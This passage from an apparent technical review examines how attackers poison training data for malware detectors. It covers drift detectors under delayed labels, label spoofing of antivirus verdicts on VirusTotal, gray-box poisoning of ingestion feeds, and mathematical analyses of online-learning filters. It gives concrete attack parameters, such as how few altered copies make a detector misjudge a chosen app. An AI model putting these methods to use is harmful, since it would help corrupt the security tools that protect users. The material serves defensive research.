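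Another drift detector, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), keeps a window of recent results and compares the older part with the newer part. Suppose the classifier misjudged 4% of the 800 older items and 12% of the 200 newest. If the difference exceeds ADWIN's threshold, ADWIN discards the 800 older items, and the classifier retrains on the remaining 200.

Ceschin and colleagues used the drift detector ADWIN in their experiment with withheld labels. It improved malware detection when labels were immediate and reduced it when labels arrived a day late. The apps came from AndroZoo, a large research collection of Android apps. The classifier was an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each app and keep learning as labels arrive.

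Delayed labels can make a drift detector a disadvantage. Suppose that labels take 30 days and a new malware campaign runs from day 100 to day 120. The classifier misses it, but its measured error rate does not rise until the first labels arrive on day 130. On day 133, ADWIN reports drift, discards the older data and has the classifier relearn from apps that appeared up to day 103. By then the campaign has been over for almost two weeks. The classifier has adapted to malware that no longer circulates and lost its examples of older malware, some of which may still be in use. Without ADWIN, the classifier would also learn about the campaign too late, but it would keep the older examples.

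Ceschin and colleagues attribute the extra missed malware to the outdated concept. It is less clear that this explains such a large effect after a single day, since malware rarely changes completely overnight. Part of the loss may come from groups of similar apps that appear together. If labels are immediate, the model can learn from the first app in a group and catch the others within hours, but a one-day delay removes this advantage. Miller and colleagues describe malware of this kind, which is easy to detect once someone has identified the first example. Such groups would explain why the classifier without a drift detector also lost much of its performance. The experiment covers one dataset and one type of classifier, with no attacker.

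Some drift detectors need no labels. They compare recent items, or the classifier's recent outputs, with earlier ones and report drift if the two differ too much. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that these detectors may be useful when labels are late. But such detectors can show only that something has changed. If thousands of legitimate apps adopt a new advertising component, the change may look just like a new malware family. An attacker can also cause a change on purpose by releasing enough unusual files.

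### Drift staged by an attacker

Korycki and Krawczyk (2022), in *Adversarial concept drift detection under poisoning attacks for robust data stream mining*, studied attackers who insert false data to imitate a drift or to hide a real one. They distinguish two kinds of this adversarial concept drift:

- **Instance-based attacks** insert separate corrupted items, such as items with the wrong label. They usually do not set off a false drift alarm, but they can slow the model's adaptation to a real drift or make it fit the noise.
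- **Concept-based attacks** insert groups of items that resemble each other and together look like a genuine new pattern. They can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. If the group imitates the old pattern instead, the model may fail to adapt to a real change.

Outlier filters may catch some isolated corrupted items but are much less likely to catch a coherent group. False drift can also use up analysts' time, because an active learning system may select the attacker's items for review.

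A model that discards old data could be vulnerable even when every label is correct. Suppose that engines take 19 days to recognise new malware and the operator uses ADWIN. An attacker releases a large burst of crude, disposable malware on day 0. Its labels arrive on day 19, the error rate jumps, and ADWIN discards the older data. The attacker then sends an old type of malware that the previous model could detect but that is rare in the new model's training data. The attacker can use the label delay to estimate roughly when to send it. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, and it would work only if the burst was large enough to change the overall error rate.

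### A drift detector that learns what the stream looks like

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to withstand both kinds of attack. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress items and reconstruct them. In this version, it reconstructs both an item's features and its label. The reconstruction error for one item is

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ).

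Here xᵢ are the item's features, yₖ is 1 for the item's class and 0 for every other class, and letters with marks above them are the network's reconstructions. R is small if recent items resemble those the network has learned from.

The detector averages R over small batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of values helps predict another. If the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one, the detector reports drift.

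An attacker could still corrupt the network itself, because it keeps learning from the stream. Korycki and Krawczyk therefore added two protections. One limits how much extreme items can change the network's parameters. The other models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. When they tested the protections separately, the limit helped more against instance-based attacks, and the noise model helped more against concept-based ones.

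### Results with many and few labels

They compared their detector with five others on 12 data streams, including records of network intrusions and botnet traffic. Each detector worked with the same type of decision tree. For the instance-based attacks, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the items, chosen at random. For the concept-based attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 items each. Even 100 concepts add up to only 25,000 items, compared with 3.1 million in the intrusion dataset.

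To measure robustness, they defined the relative loss at attack level l as

(M₀ − M_l) / M₀,

where M₀ is the performance on clean data and M_l the performance under attack. If accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.72, for example, the loss is 0.2. They combine the losses at all attack levels into a weighted average.

The published scores do not fit this definition. A smaller loss should be better, but Korycki and Krawczyk rank the detectors with the highest scores first. Their formula for the average also divides by the number of levels twice, once through the weights and once more afterward, so with five levels no score could exceed 0.2, but most do. The scores would make sense as the share of performance that remains under attack, but the paper does not define them that way. The table gives the averages over the 12 streams for the new detector and for WSTD, the best-ranked of the other five. WSTD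 compares older and newer results using a Wilcoxon rank sum test.

| Attack | Labels available | New detector | WSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Instance-based | 5% to 30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Concept-based | 5% to 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Because of the problem with the measure, the ranking of the detectors is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The new detector came first on every stream in all four settings. Curves of the classifier's accuracy, which do not depend on the disputed measure, also showed the new detector holding up better as the attacks grew stronger. However, the attacks were fairly simple. The researchers chose the items to mislabel at random, and no attacker adjusted the false concepts to get around the new detector's protections.

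The tests with few labels do not show what would happen with late ones. When only 10% of items are labeled but the labels arrive immediately, the drift detector still gets a small sample of current data. When all the labels arrive 19 days late, it gets a fully labeled set of data that is 19 days old. Ceschin and colleagues studied delayed labels without an attacker, and Korycki and Krawczyk tested attacks with no label delay. No published experiment appears to combine an attack with delayed labels.

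Late labels would probably affect the new detector in particular, because its reconstruction error includes the label. If it waited for mature labels, many of the wrong labels in the instance-based attack would be gone, but it would recognise a real change weeks late. If it used provisional labels, it could react immediately, but undetected malware would reach it labelled "harmless". Its limit on extreme items would offer little protection against malware that resembles legitimate apps.

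### Predicting, selecting or waiting

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for ways to update malware detectors before all labels are known. *ADAPT* (2025) addresses the long periods in which late labels leave users exposed to new threats. Like DroidEvolver, it retrains the model on the model's own predictions, which carries the poisoning risk described earlier.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) covers active and semi-supervised learning on files that have no labels yet, for detectors that operators update in batches. Miller and colleagues combined these ideas in 2015 in a system that labelled the highest-scoring files automatically and sent the next highest to reviewers.

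*SEED* (2026) instead delays some of the training data. This malware detector keeps a buffer of old files and trains on them repeatedly so that it does not forget them. If a file in the buffer has a wrong label, the model relearns the error at every update, and the researchers found that such labels significantly reduced performance. They therefore held new files back from the buffer for one, three or eleven months, by which time the antivirus verdicts should be more accurate.

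Waiting does less harm for the buffer than it would for the detector's whole training set, because the buffer is meant to preserve older knowledge. It also gives engines time to recognise malware they missed at first. But even an eleven-month wait would not have corrected the label of the app followed in *Maat*, and waiting may not stop an attacker who manipulates the verdicts themselves, as in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

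## Attacks on the antivirus verdicts that train malware detectors

An attacker can manipulate antivirus verdicts by changing what the engines scan. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, and the verdicts on it can become training labels for detectors the attacker knows nothing about.

### From a submitted file to a training label

VirusTotal stores each uploaded file with the antivirus engines' verdicts, and subscribers can download both. Dataset builders collect recent files and label each by how many engines flag it, and operators train detectors on these datasets.

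In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe these steps for a public dataset of 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. They retrieved the verdicts on each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to one another flagged it. They discarded the rest.

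Most researchers have been less careful. Of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed in 2020, 104 used a single snapshot of the verdicts. Fifty counted a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it.

An attacker who can change an antivirus verdict needs no access to the detector, because antivirus engines and detectors classify files differently. An engine often looks for a signature, a short pattern taken from known malware, while a trained detector combines many properties of the whole file. EMBER2024, for example, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. A small change to a file can add or remove a signature while leaving nearly all these numbers the same. The altered file then has the wrong label but almost the same numbers as the original, so a detector that trains on it may also misclassify the original.

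The attacker can't control whether a dataset builder selects the file. Joyce and colleagues, for example, drew files at random until they had filled a weekly quota. The experiments below all assume that the poisoned files reach the training data.

*Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that in March 2013 someone fed Microsoft's automated antivirus systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus signatures. The systems then falsely detected three legitimate programs, including a printer installer. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours, but they had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder's slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), add that many antivirus companies had passed the files to one another and added detections for them. One partner copied Microsoft's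 signature and raised the same false alarm. The attack targeted automated signature production, but it exploited the same trust in submitted files.

### Harmless apps with malicious labels

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "label spoofing" for attacks that make antivirus engines label harmless files as malicious. The attacker adds an inactive trace of known malware to an Android app, in a place that common detectors ignore. The engines recognise the trace, but the app works as before and the detector's description of it does not change. The researchers acknowledge that it is debatable whether the engines are wrong, since the trace does come from malware.

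The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, with an average of 13 detections out of 62. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps in the same way without the trace, and no engine flagged any of them. They marked the 160 altered apps as research samples and later had VirusTotal delete them. To avoid contaminating other people's training data, they simulated the rest of the attack by assigning the false labels themselves.

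In the first simulation, the researchers trained detectors on about 33,000 apps after relabelling some of the benign ones as malicious. The table shows the share of malware that three detectors caught with each detector's threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of benign apps. All three used Drebin, a set of features that includes an app's permissions and the network addresses it contains.

| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
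|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 92.4% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 56.6% | 46.7% |

In most of Lan and colleagues' results, 1% poison, or 328 apps, lowered the detectors' performance by at most two percentage points. That is too little to support their description of the attack as a denial of service that already works at 1%. The neural network's drop was larger at a stricter setting that allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of benign apps, where 1% poison reduced the share of malware it caught from 54.9% to 43.3%, although its results varied widely between runs.

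Much less poison was enough to make a detector flag one chosen app as malicious. The researchers added five altered descriptions of TikTok, labelled malicious, which made up 0.015% of the training data. At the 1% false alarm setting, the support vector machine and the boosted trees then flagged the real TikTok in all ten runs, and the neural network did so in eight. Detection of malware hardly changed, so a test of overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack. Lan and colleagues call this an integrity attack, but in this report's terms it is a targeted availability attack because it causes a false alarm.

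A stricter threshold gave some protection. At the 0.1% setting, the support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned copies, but it caught only about 57% of malware.

The researchers also tried Deep k-NN, a defence that looks for mislabelled training items by comparing each item's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Against 100 poisoned copies of TikTok, it made almost no difference at the 1% setting, because the copies were one another's nearest neighbours and all carried the same false label. The defence also did harm when there was no attack. One version reduced the share of malware caught by a random forest from 85.4% to 70.1%.

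### Changing verdicts in both directions

The attack on Android apps depends on knowing which part of an app the detector ignores, and an operator who started examining that part could see the trace. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* presents an attack on Windows programs that does not rely on such a blind spot. The attacker sees only the antivirus verdicts and knows nothing about the detector's features, learning algorithm or training data. The changes are so small that the altered file should look much like the original to almost any detector.

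The attack can make harmless programs look malicious to the engines, or make malware look benign, which allows an integrity attack. Against single engines, it changed the verdict on an average of 91% of malware and, for ten of the 13 engines tested, an average of 86% of harmless programs. The researchers found no change that made the other three engines label harmless programs malicious.

They then built a stricter labelling service from all 13 engines, which labelled a file benign only if every engine agreed. They used a collection of 241,070 files to train eight detectors of very different designs, including some that read raw bytes and some that turn programs into images. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added altered copies of each to the training data.

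The detectors misjudged the original targets 56% of the time with five copies per target, the smallest number used, and 92% of the time with 100. In the larger attack, the copies for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training data. The paper reports 0.06%, which is the figure for one target. Tests with a single target suggest that the attack does not need the larger total. About 100 copies of either the WannaCry ransomware or a component of Kaspersky's antivirus program were enough to mislead all eight detectors about that file.

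The poisoned detectors still did well on other files. Their average F1 score fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%.

On VirusTotal itself, the attack worked only for making harmless programs look malicious. When the researchers submitted 30 altered harmless programs, the average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9, far above the five that Joyce and colleagues require for a malicious label. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still malicious by the same rule. The researchers estimate that changing the verdicts of all 70 or so engines would still alter only a tiny part of a file, but they did not demonstrate this.

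The best of the six defences tested lowered the attack's average success rate from 92% to 82%. Five were filters that removed the 5% of training files in each class that looked most suspicious, and the sixth combined models trained on separate portions of the data. Removing 5% would have eliminated all the poison if the filters had ranked the files correctly. But most of the filters look for files that stand out in some way, and the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones.

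### Malware in the incoming feed

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studies what happens when malware with a benign label reaches a detector's training feed. The attacker has partial ("gray-box") knowledge of the system. They know roughly how the defender turns programs into numbers, but have no access to the defender's model or private training data. The attacker trains a substitute detector on public data, then alters malware without breaking it and looks for versions that the substitute classifies as benign.

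The researchers combined Windows programs with data from EMBER2024. They used 40% for the defender's original training set and 20% each for the incoming feed, filter training and the final test. The published results come from a preliminary trial on a smaller set of 12,500 files, with 1,400 malware files set aside for the attacker to alter.

The defender's detector used gradient-boosted decision trees. The researchers assigned the false "benign" labels themselves instead of obtaining them from antivirus engines. The table shows the detector's performance after one round of retraining. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

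| Poison in the training data | Malware caught | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 |
| 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 |
| 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.993 |
| 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.993 |
| 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.992 |
| 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 |

The smallest amount of poison did the most damage, causing the detector to miss 140 out of 1,000 malicious files instead of 53. These poisoned files had also been changed the least. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that light changes leave a file closer to the detector's decision boundary, where a false label has more influence.

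However, the AUC hardly changed, so the detector could still rank malicious files above benign ones almost as well as before. The score at which it raised an alarm rose from 0.60 to 0.79, which reduced detection and also cut false alarms by more than two-thirds. An operator could probably recover much of the lost detection by moving the threshold back.

The false labels may have raised the threshold, which the defender chose to limit false alarms to 0.5%. If the defender set it using the poisoned data, any poisoned file that the detector correctly flagged would have counted as a false alarm. With 2.85% poison in otherwise balanced data, about 5.5% of the files labelled benign are malware. To keep alarms on files labelled benign down to 0.5%, the defender would have to raise the threshold above the scores of most of the poisoned files. Heavier changes could do less harm because they make the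 poisoned files easier to learn as a separate group with low scores. Dolejš and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, choosing the threshold on a reference set with trusted labels would prevent much of the damage.

When the researchers added the same files with correct labels, performance remained stable. They conclude that the false labels caused the damage, not the altered files themselves. This control is important to the argument, but the paper reports it in one sentence and gives no figures.

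The alterations also seem to have contributed little in the worst case. The substitute detector classified 32.6% of the lightly altered malware as benign, but the changes reversed its decision on only 2.9%. It had missed most of the others before they were altered. A similar set of files could therefore reach a real feed without anyone manipulating verdicts, because engines had not yet recognised some new malware.

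### What the filter removes from 10,000 files

Dolejš and colleagues tested an update gate that admits a file to training only if an ensemble of three models agrees unanimously on its label. All three models use the same learning algorithm, but one uses the frequency of each byte value, another uses text and software libraries, and the third uses the file's structure. The researchers trained the models on separate data with trusted labels.

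The gate removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of clean data. The paper also describes the lightly altered files that did the most damage as highly detectable, but gives no percentage for them.

In a feed of 10,000 clean files, the gate would keep 8,450 and withhold 1,550. If 300 heavily altered malware files arrived as well, the gate would stop about 287 and let 13 through. Fewer than one in six of the 1,837 withheld files would be poison. A team that could review 80 files a day, as in the 2015 malware study described earlier, would need 23 days to check them all, and it could never catch up if the feed brought 10,000 files every day.

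The operator could discard the withheld files without review, but would then lose 15.5% of the clean data even on days without an attack. The loss would probably fall disproportionately on unfamiliar programs, including the first examples of new malware and new legitimate software, because the ensemble, like an anomaly gate, is most likely to withhold them.

A gate that used only the structural model might raise fewer false alarms. That model alone caught 94.2% of the heavily altered files, and the other two added only 1.4 percentage points. In the final test, the structural model wrongly flagged 4.8% of benign files, while the byte model wrongly flagged 17.6%. If half of the 10,000 clean files were benign, those rates would produce 240 and 880 false alarms. The other two models might still be useful against an attacker who learned to deceive the structural model, but the attacker in this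 study adjusted files only against the substitute detector.

The experiment also covers only one round of poisoning. If the operator retrained the gate on files it had accepted, the 13 that got through could begin to poison the gate gradually.

### Would waiting for verdicts help?

None of the three studies tested whether waiting for verdicts to settle would stop its attack. The answer must be inferred from research on how verdicts change, and it depends on whether the attack gets benign files labeled malicious or malicious files labeled benign.

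Waiting can correct the labels of malware first marked benign. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine missed at first, but that at least five unrelated engines flagged in a rescan at least 30 days later. The collection leaves out any malware the engines still missed, which would have counted as benign.

Of these attacks, waiting would therefore be most likely to defeat the one on the incoming feed, provided its false labels came from engines that were slow to recognise the malware. Once they recognised it, the malware would enter training with the correct label, and the control experiment suggests it would then do no harm. The detector would still lag behind recent malware.

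Waiting might also defeat the integrity attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, because many engines on VirusTotal still recognised the altered malware and others could add signatures for it later. But the altered copies only have to enter training, so they don't need to run, and antivirus companies have little reason to analyse a broken file that never infects anyone. Some engines may flag such files anyway. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, records a case in which someone produced many variants of a ransomware file, and the variants were labelled as the same ransomware family even though some couldn't run.

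For harmless files labelled malicious, waiting would probably achieve little. The 2015 malware study found that files rarely lose many detections over time. An average app from the experiment by Lan and colleagues would have to lose nine of its 13 detections to fall below five, and the altered Windows programs would have to lose about 21 of their 26. The count could rise if antivirus companies copied one another's detections, as they did in 2013. Microsoft corrected its mistakes quickly that year, but those mistakes affected real customers. An altered app that exists only to poison training data has no users to complain about a false alarm.

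It is also unclear how long an operator should wait. In a year of daily scans, Zhu and colleagues found that only 9.4% of the files had stabilized by day 50, meaning that none of the 65 engines changed its verdict on them again during the study. More than half of all changes reversed quickly, usually by the next day. Labeling a file malicious only when the number of engines that detect it reaches a threshold smooths out many of these changes.

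### Checking where files come from

After the 2013 attacks, Microsoft changed how it used other companies' files and verdicts. It began to detect crafted clean files automatically and stopped giving extra weight to files that other companies had flagged. It also wanted companies that share samples to state where each sample came from. Batchelder and Jia give no measurements of how well these changes worked, but they describe a case that shows why a file's origin matters. Two crafted files entered a test set at AV-Test, an organisation that evaluates antivirus products. Antivirus companies had passed the files to an intermediary, which passed them to testers, and each recipient relied on the company before it.

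*Weaponizing Ground Truth* similarly recommends recording each file's source and keeping public submissions apart from trusted collections. It also recommends running suspicious files in isolation or having people inspect them, especially when engines disagree or a label changes abruptly. Many verdicts change for a day and then change back, so an operator would need to ignore these brief reversals to avoid checking many ordinary files. The paper did not test any of these measures.

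The paper also proposes limiting the number of similar files in training, because the attack relies on many copies of each target. Joyce and colleagues already leave out near-duplicates of files selected in the same week. If their method recognised all the altered copies, at most one copy per target could enter each week, and an attacker would need almost two years to plant 100. However, planting five would take only five weeks, and five were enough in the TikTok simulation. Comparing files across the whole training period would prevent this slower attack, but it could also exclude new versions of legitimate programs that differ little from the old ones.

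Lan and colleagues suggest looking for files with nearly identical features but opposite labels. For example, an operator with a trusted copy of TikTok could notice that several near-copies had arrived labelled as malware. Lan and colleagues also point out that altering an Android app invalidates its developer's digital signature, which shows who released the app and that nobody has changed it since. Antivirus companies could keep a list of trusted signatures to tell some genuine apps from altered ones. An operator could use the same list to override a poisoned detector's false alarm about the genuine TikTok. This would protect well-known apps better than those from small developers, whose signatures are less likely to be on the list.

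## Mathematical models of poisoning an online classifier

The experiments described so far show how particular attacks performed on particular data. To find out when a defence must work or must fail, researchers have studied a simpler detector that they can analyse exactly, a linear classifier that learns from one item at a time. Most of them assume that each label arrives with its item, so further work is needed to see what their results mean for late labels.

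### Online gradient descent

A linear classifier scores an item by multiplying each feature value by a weight and adding up the results. If x is the list of feature values and w the list of weights, the score is w·x, and the classifier treats the item as harmful if the score is positive. The label y is +1 for a harmful item and −1 for a harmless one, so y(w·x) is positive whenever the classifier is right.

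A loss function turns the score and the label into a penalty. Two common ones are

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))).

Hinge loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. Logistic loss keeps shrinking as the score improves, but never reaches zero.

After each item, online gradient descent changes the weights a little to reduce the loss on that item:

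w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t), x(t), y(t)).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss ℓ rises fastest, and η is the step size. With hinge loss, the update adds ηyx to the weights if y(w·x) is below 1 and otherwise leaves them unchanged. With logistic loss, it adds ηyx/(1 + e^(y(w·x))), which is large for a misclassified item and tiny for one already classified correctly with confidence.

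Both updates depend on the label y and the features x only through their product yx. Giving an item a false label therefore has the same effect on the weights as keeping its true label and replacing x with −x. An attacker who cannot falsify labels may still get this effect by choosing the features.

If the label arrives D items late, the learner can apply the update when it comes:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t−D), x(t−D), y(t−D)).

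*Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation with Application to Network Flow Classification* (Li, Liang and Tizghadam, INFOCOM 2021) presents this rule. The rule computes the gradient at the old weights, which classified the item, and applies it to the current weights. A pipeline that uses provisional labels still updates immediately, with a guess in place of y(t).

### One model or every model

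*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, as a spammer would when preparing for one large campaign on a known date. In the fully-online setting, the attacker cares about every model along the way, as a fraudster who steals every day would.

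Let f(w) be the harm that a model with weights w does, such as its error rate, and let T be the length of the stream. The semi-online attacker looks for the stream S that solves

maximise f(w(T))

subject to two conditions: S differs from the clean stream in at most K items, and the weights follow the online gradient descent update. The fully-online attacker maximises the sum f(w(1)) + … + f(w(T)) under the same conditions. In both settings, the attacker knows the whole clean stream in advance, including its order, as well as the learning algorithm and any defence.

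Poisoning an online classifier is harder than poisoning a model that trains on a fixed dataset, because changing one item affects every later model. The attacker must also decide where in the stream to act. There are about 2 × 10^55 ways to choose 40 items out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly changes the item with the largest effect on the attacker's goal. The interval attack looks for the best K consecutive items to change. The teach-and-reinforce attack changes some items at the start and spreads the rest of the changes evenly over the stream.

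They tested these attacks on streams of 400 items from four datasets, one of them a mix of spam and legitimate email. The incremental and interval attacks generally did best when only the final model mattered, and teach-and-reinforce did best when every model mattered. On the three real datasets, simply flipping labels and an attack that ignored the order of the items were both less effective.

The best moment to attack depended on the step size. When the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, the incremental and interval attacks on the final model mostly changed items near the end of the stream. Later updates have little time to undo this damage, and if labels arrive late, the operator cannot yet check these items.

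When the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the attacks concentrated on the start of the stream and did more damage. Wang and Chaudhuri suspected that the model then depends too heavily on a few early items. They recommended methods in which no model relies on just a few items, such as classifying with the average of all models from the second half of the stream so far. They did not test this. Averaging should reduce the effect of a short burst of poison, but it would also slow the model's recovery once the true labels arrive.

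### Four filters

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied how quickly a semi-online attacker can move a classifier's weights to a chosen target when the learner filters every item before training on it. The attacker can add items anywhere in the stream and knows exactly which items the filter admits. They analysed four filters for a classifier with logistic loss.

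Two of the filters use the centroid, or average item, of each class. The centroids are μ₊ for the harmful class and μ₋ for the harmless class, and μ_y is the centroid of the class given by the item's label. The learner calculates the centroids from a clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter.

Suppose there are two features, with centroids μ₊ = (2, 0) and μ₋ = (−2, 0), and the current weights are (1, 0). The attacker wants to reverse the weights to (−1, 0) so that the classifier swaps the two classes. The table applies the theorems to this case.

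| Filter | Items it admits | Reversing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Length of x at most R | Fast for every R |
| Labelling oracle | Length of x at most R, with the label an annotator gives it | Impossible if the annotator is always right |
| Distance to centroid | Distance from x to μ_y at most L | Fast if L is above 2, otherwise impossible |
| Slab | \|(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)\| at most L | Fast if L is above 8, otherwise impossible |

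"Fast" means the number of poisoned items grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. The attacker sends items that point from the current weights towards the target, and each one removes at least a fixed share of the remaining distance. For example, if the step size is 1, the target has length 1 and each poisoned item is a tenth as long as the remaining distance, every item removes at least 4.75% of that distance. At most 1% is left after 95 items, and at most 0.01% after 190. A stricter norm limit forces the attacker to use shorter items but cannot stop the attack.

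The proof of impossibility relies on every update adding a positive multiple of yx to the weights, so the total change in the weights is a sum of such multiples. With L = 6, the slab filter admits an item labelled harmful only if its first feature is between 0.5 and 3.5, and an item labelled harmless only if its first feature is between −3.5 and −0.5. The first component of yx is therefore positive for every admitted item. Each item raises the first weight, so no number of them can lower it to −1. With L = 10, the filter also admits an item labelled harmful whose first feature is −0.5, and this item lowers the first weight.

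Some filters fall between these cases because they exclude very short items but still admit others that point towards the target. Wang and colleagues gave an example in which the attacker wants to raise a single weight from 0.5 to 1, with a step size of 1. An attacker who can choose any feature value up to 10 needs only one item, with a value of about 1.63. If the filter admits only the value 10, the attack takes at least 8 items, and if it admits only 20, at least 551. Large values slow the attack because the classifier already scores such items confidently, so logistic loss hardly changes the weight. If the filter admits only the value 2.5, the first item takes the weight past the target to about 1.06, and the attacker can never reach exactly 1. Under the theorem this attack counts as impossible, although most attackers would accept a weight slightly above the target.

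The slab filter can also miss poisoning that uses new features. It measures an item only along the line between the two centroids, so in the example it ignores the second feature. With L = 6, it admits the item (−0.5, 3) labelled harmless. With hinge loss and a step size of 0.1, this item moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.05, −0.3). The classifier still separates the old classes, but it now counts the second feature as evidence that an item is harmless. The attacker could then add that feature to harmful items. The distance filter with L = 2 would reject this item, which lies 3.35 from the harmless centroid, but it would admit similar items with a smaller second feature.

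### What the filters need from labels

All four analyses assume that the learner trains on each item when it arrives, so each item must have a label by then. In the analyses of the norm limit and the two centroid filters, the attacker can choose this label, so it may be false. The centroid filters need true labels for their clean dataset, but the operator can collect those in advance.

The labelling oracle protects the detector only if the annotator's labels are immediate and correct. The mathematics holds for any fixed labelling rule, but a bad rule may admit exactly the items the attacker needs.

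Some pipelines train the detector on its own predictions instead of an annotator's labels, so the labelling rule changes with the model. An attacker can then send an item that is almost at right angles to the current weights and scores just above zero, which the model labels harmful. If the weights and the item both have length 1 and the step size is 0.1, an update with logistic loss adds about 0.05 times the item to the weights, turning them by almost three degrees. The attacker can repeat this with items chosen against the new weights each time, and after about 65 items the weights have turned through 180 degrees, provided no honest items arrive in between. No number of items can achieve this reversal if an annotator labels each one correctly and immediately.

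### Learning faster than the attacker poisons

Clean items also change the weights, so an attack that works on the final model may do little harm to earlier versions of it. Wang and colleagues compared two artificial tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned item for every ten clean ones and the only defence is a norm limit.

In one task, items have a single feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so any one clean item is enough to learn the task. Apart from a possible mistake on the first item, the attacker cannot cause more errors than there are poisoned items, so at most about 10% of clean items are misclassified.

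The other task has 10,000 features, and each clean item contains only one of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can make the classifier misclassify at least half of the first million clean items. Each clean item trains the classifier on one feature, but the norm limit lets a poisoned item contain a little of every feature. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploited a similar imbalance.

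Experiments on real data, with poison making up 10% of each stream, agreed with this. The easiest of the four datasets described breast tumours with nine features, and clean items quickly undid the poison's effect. The hardest consisted of film reviews with 100 features, and under the weaker filters the attacker caused more errors than there were poisoned items.

The slab filter did best on all four datasets. In the semi-online tests, it could make the attack impossible while admitting 70% to 80% of clean items. Distances to the centroid vary in every direction, so a distance limit strict enough to stop the attack tends to exclude more clean items. In the fully online tests, most of the lowest error rates came from filters that admitted 70% or 90% of clean items, because stricter filters slowed learning.

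Whether learning outpaces poisoning depends on how soon the honest labels and the attacker's false labels arrive. In these experiments, both arrived with the items. If honest labels take a month and false ones take effect at once, the classifier could fail for a month even on the one-feature task.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

Real attackers do not know which items other people will send next. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who sees each training item as it arrives and can replace it before the learner receives it. This attacker knows the learner's update rule and current model, but not the future items or the distribution that produces them.

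The attacker tries to minimise the total cost

Σ γ^t × (λ × N(w(t)) + P(x(t), a(t))).

N measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and P is the penalty for replacing the item x(t) with a(t). The factor λ sets the weight of N relative to P, and γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Poisoning an online classifier is a control problem in which the attacker must choose changes without knowing which items will come next. Two methods have been tried. In model predictive control, the attacker uses past items to simulate some future ones at each step, plans a series of changes, makes only the first and then plans again. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns from simulated attacks what change to make in each situation. It trains once, before the attack begins.

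The first test of the methods used a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters. The numbers came from groups centred on −1 and +1, and the attacker tried to move the learner's cluster centres to −3 and +3. The table shows the total cost after 500 items.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimising only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
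| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Full knowledge of future items | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the attacker's cost by less than 1%. The greedy attacker failed because it never makes large changes to an item, which raise its cost immediately and lower it only later. The two planning methods made large changes early to get the centres near the target, and afterwards needed only small ones to keep them there. In tests on ten real datasets, half of which used an online classifier with logistic loss, the greedy attack again did only slightly better than no attack. Model predictive control matched the attacker with full knowledge on all seven datasets where it could plan 80 steps ahead.

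Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on what ignorance of the distribution costs the attacker. If the stream draws from N distinct items and the attacker has seen n of them, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2γC/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2^(N+1)/δ)/(2n)),

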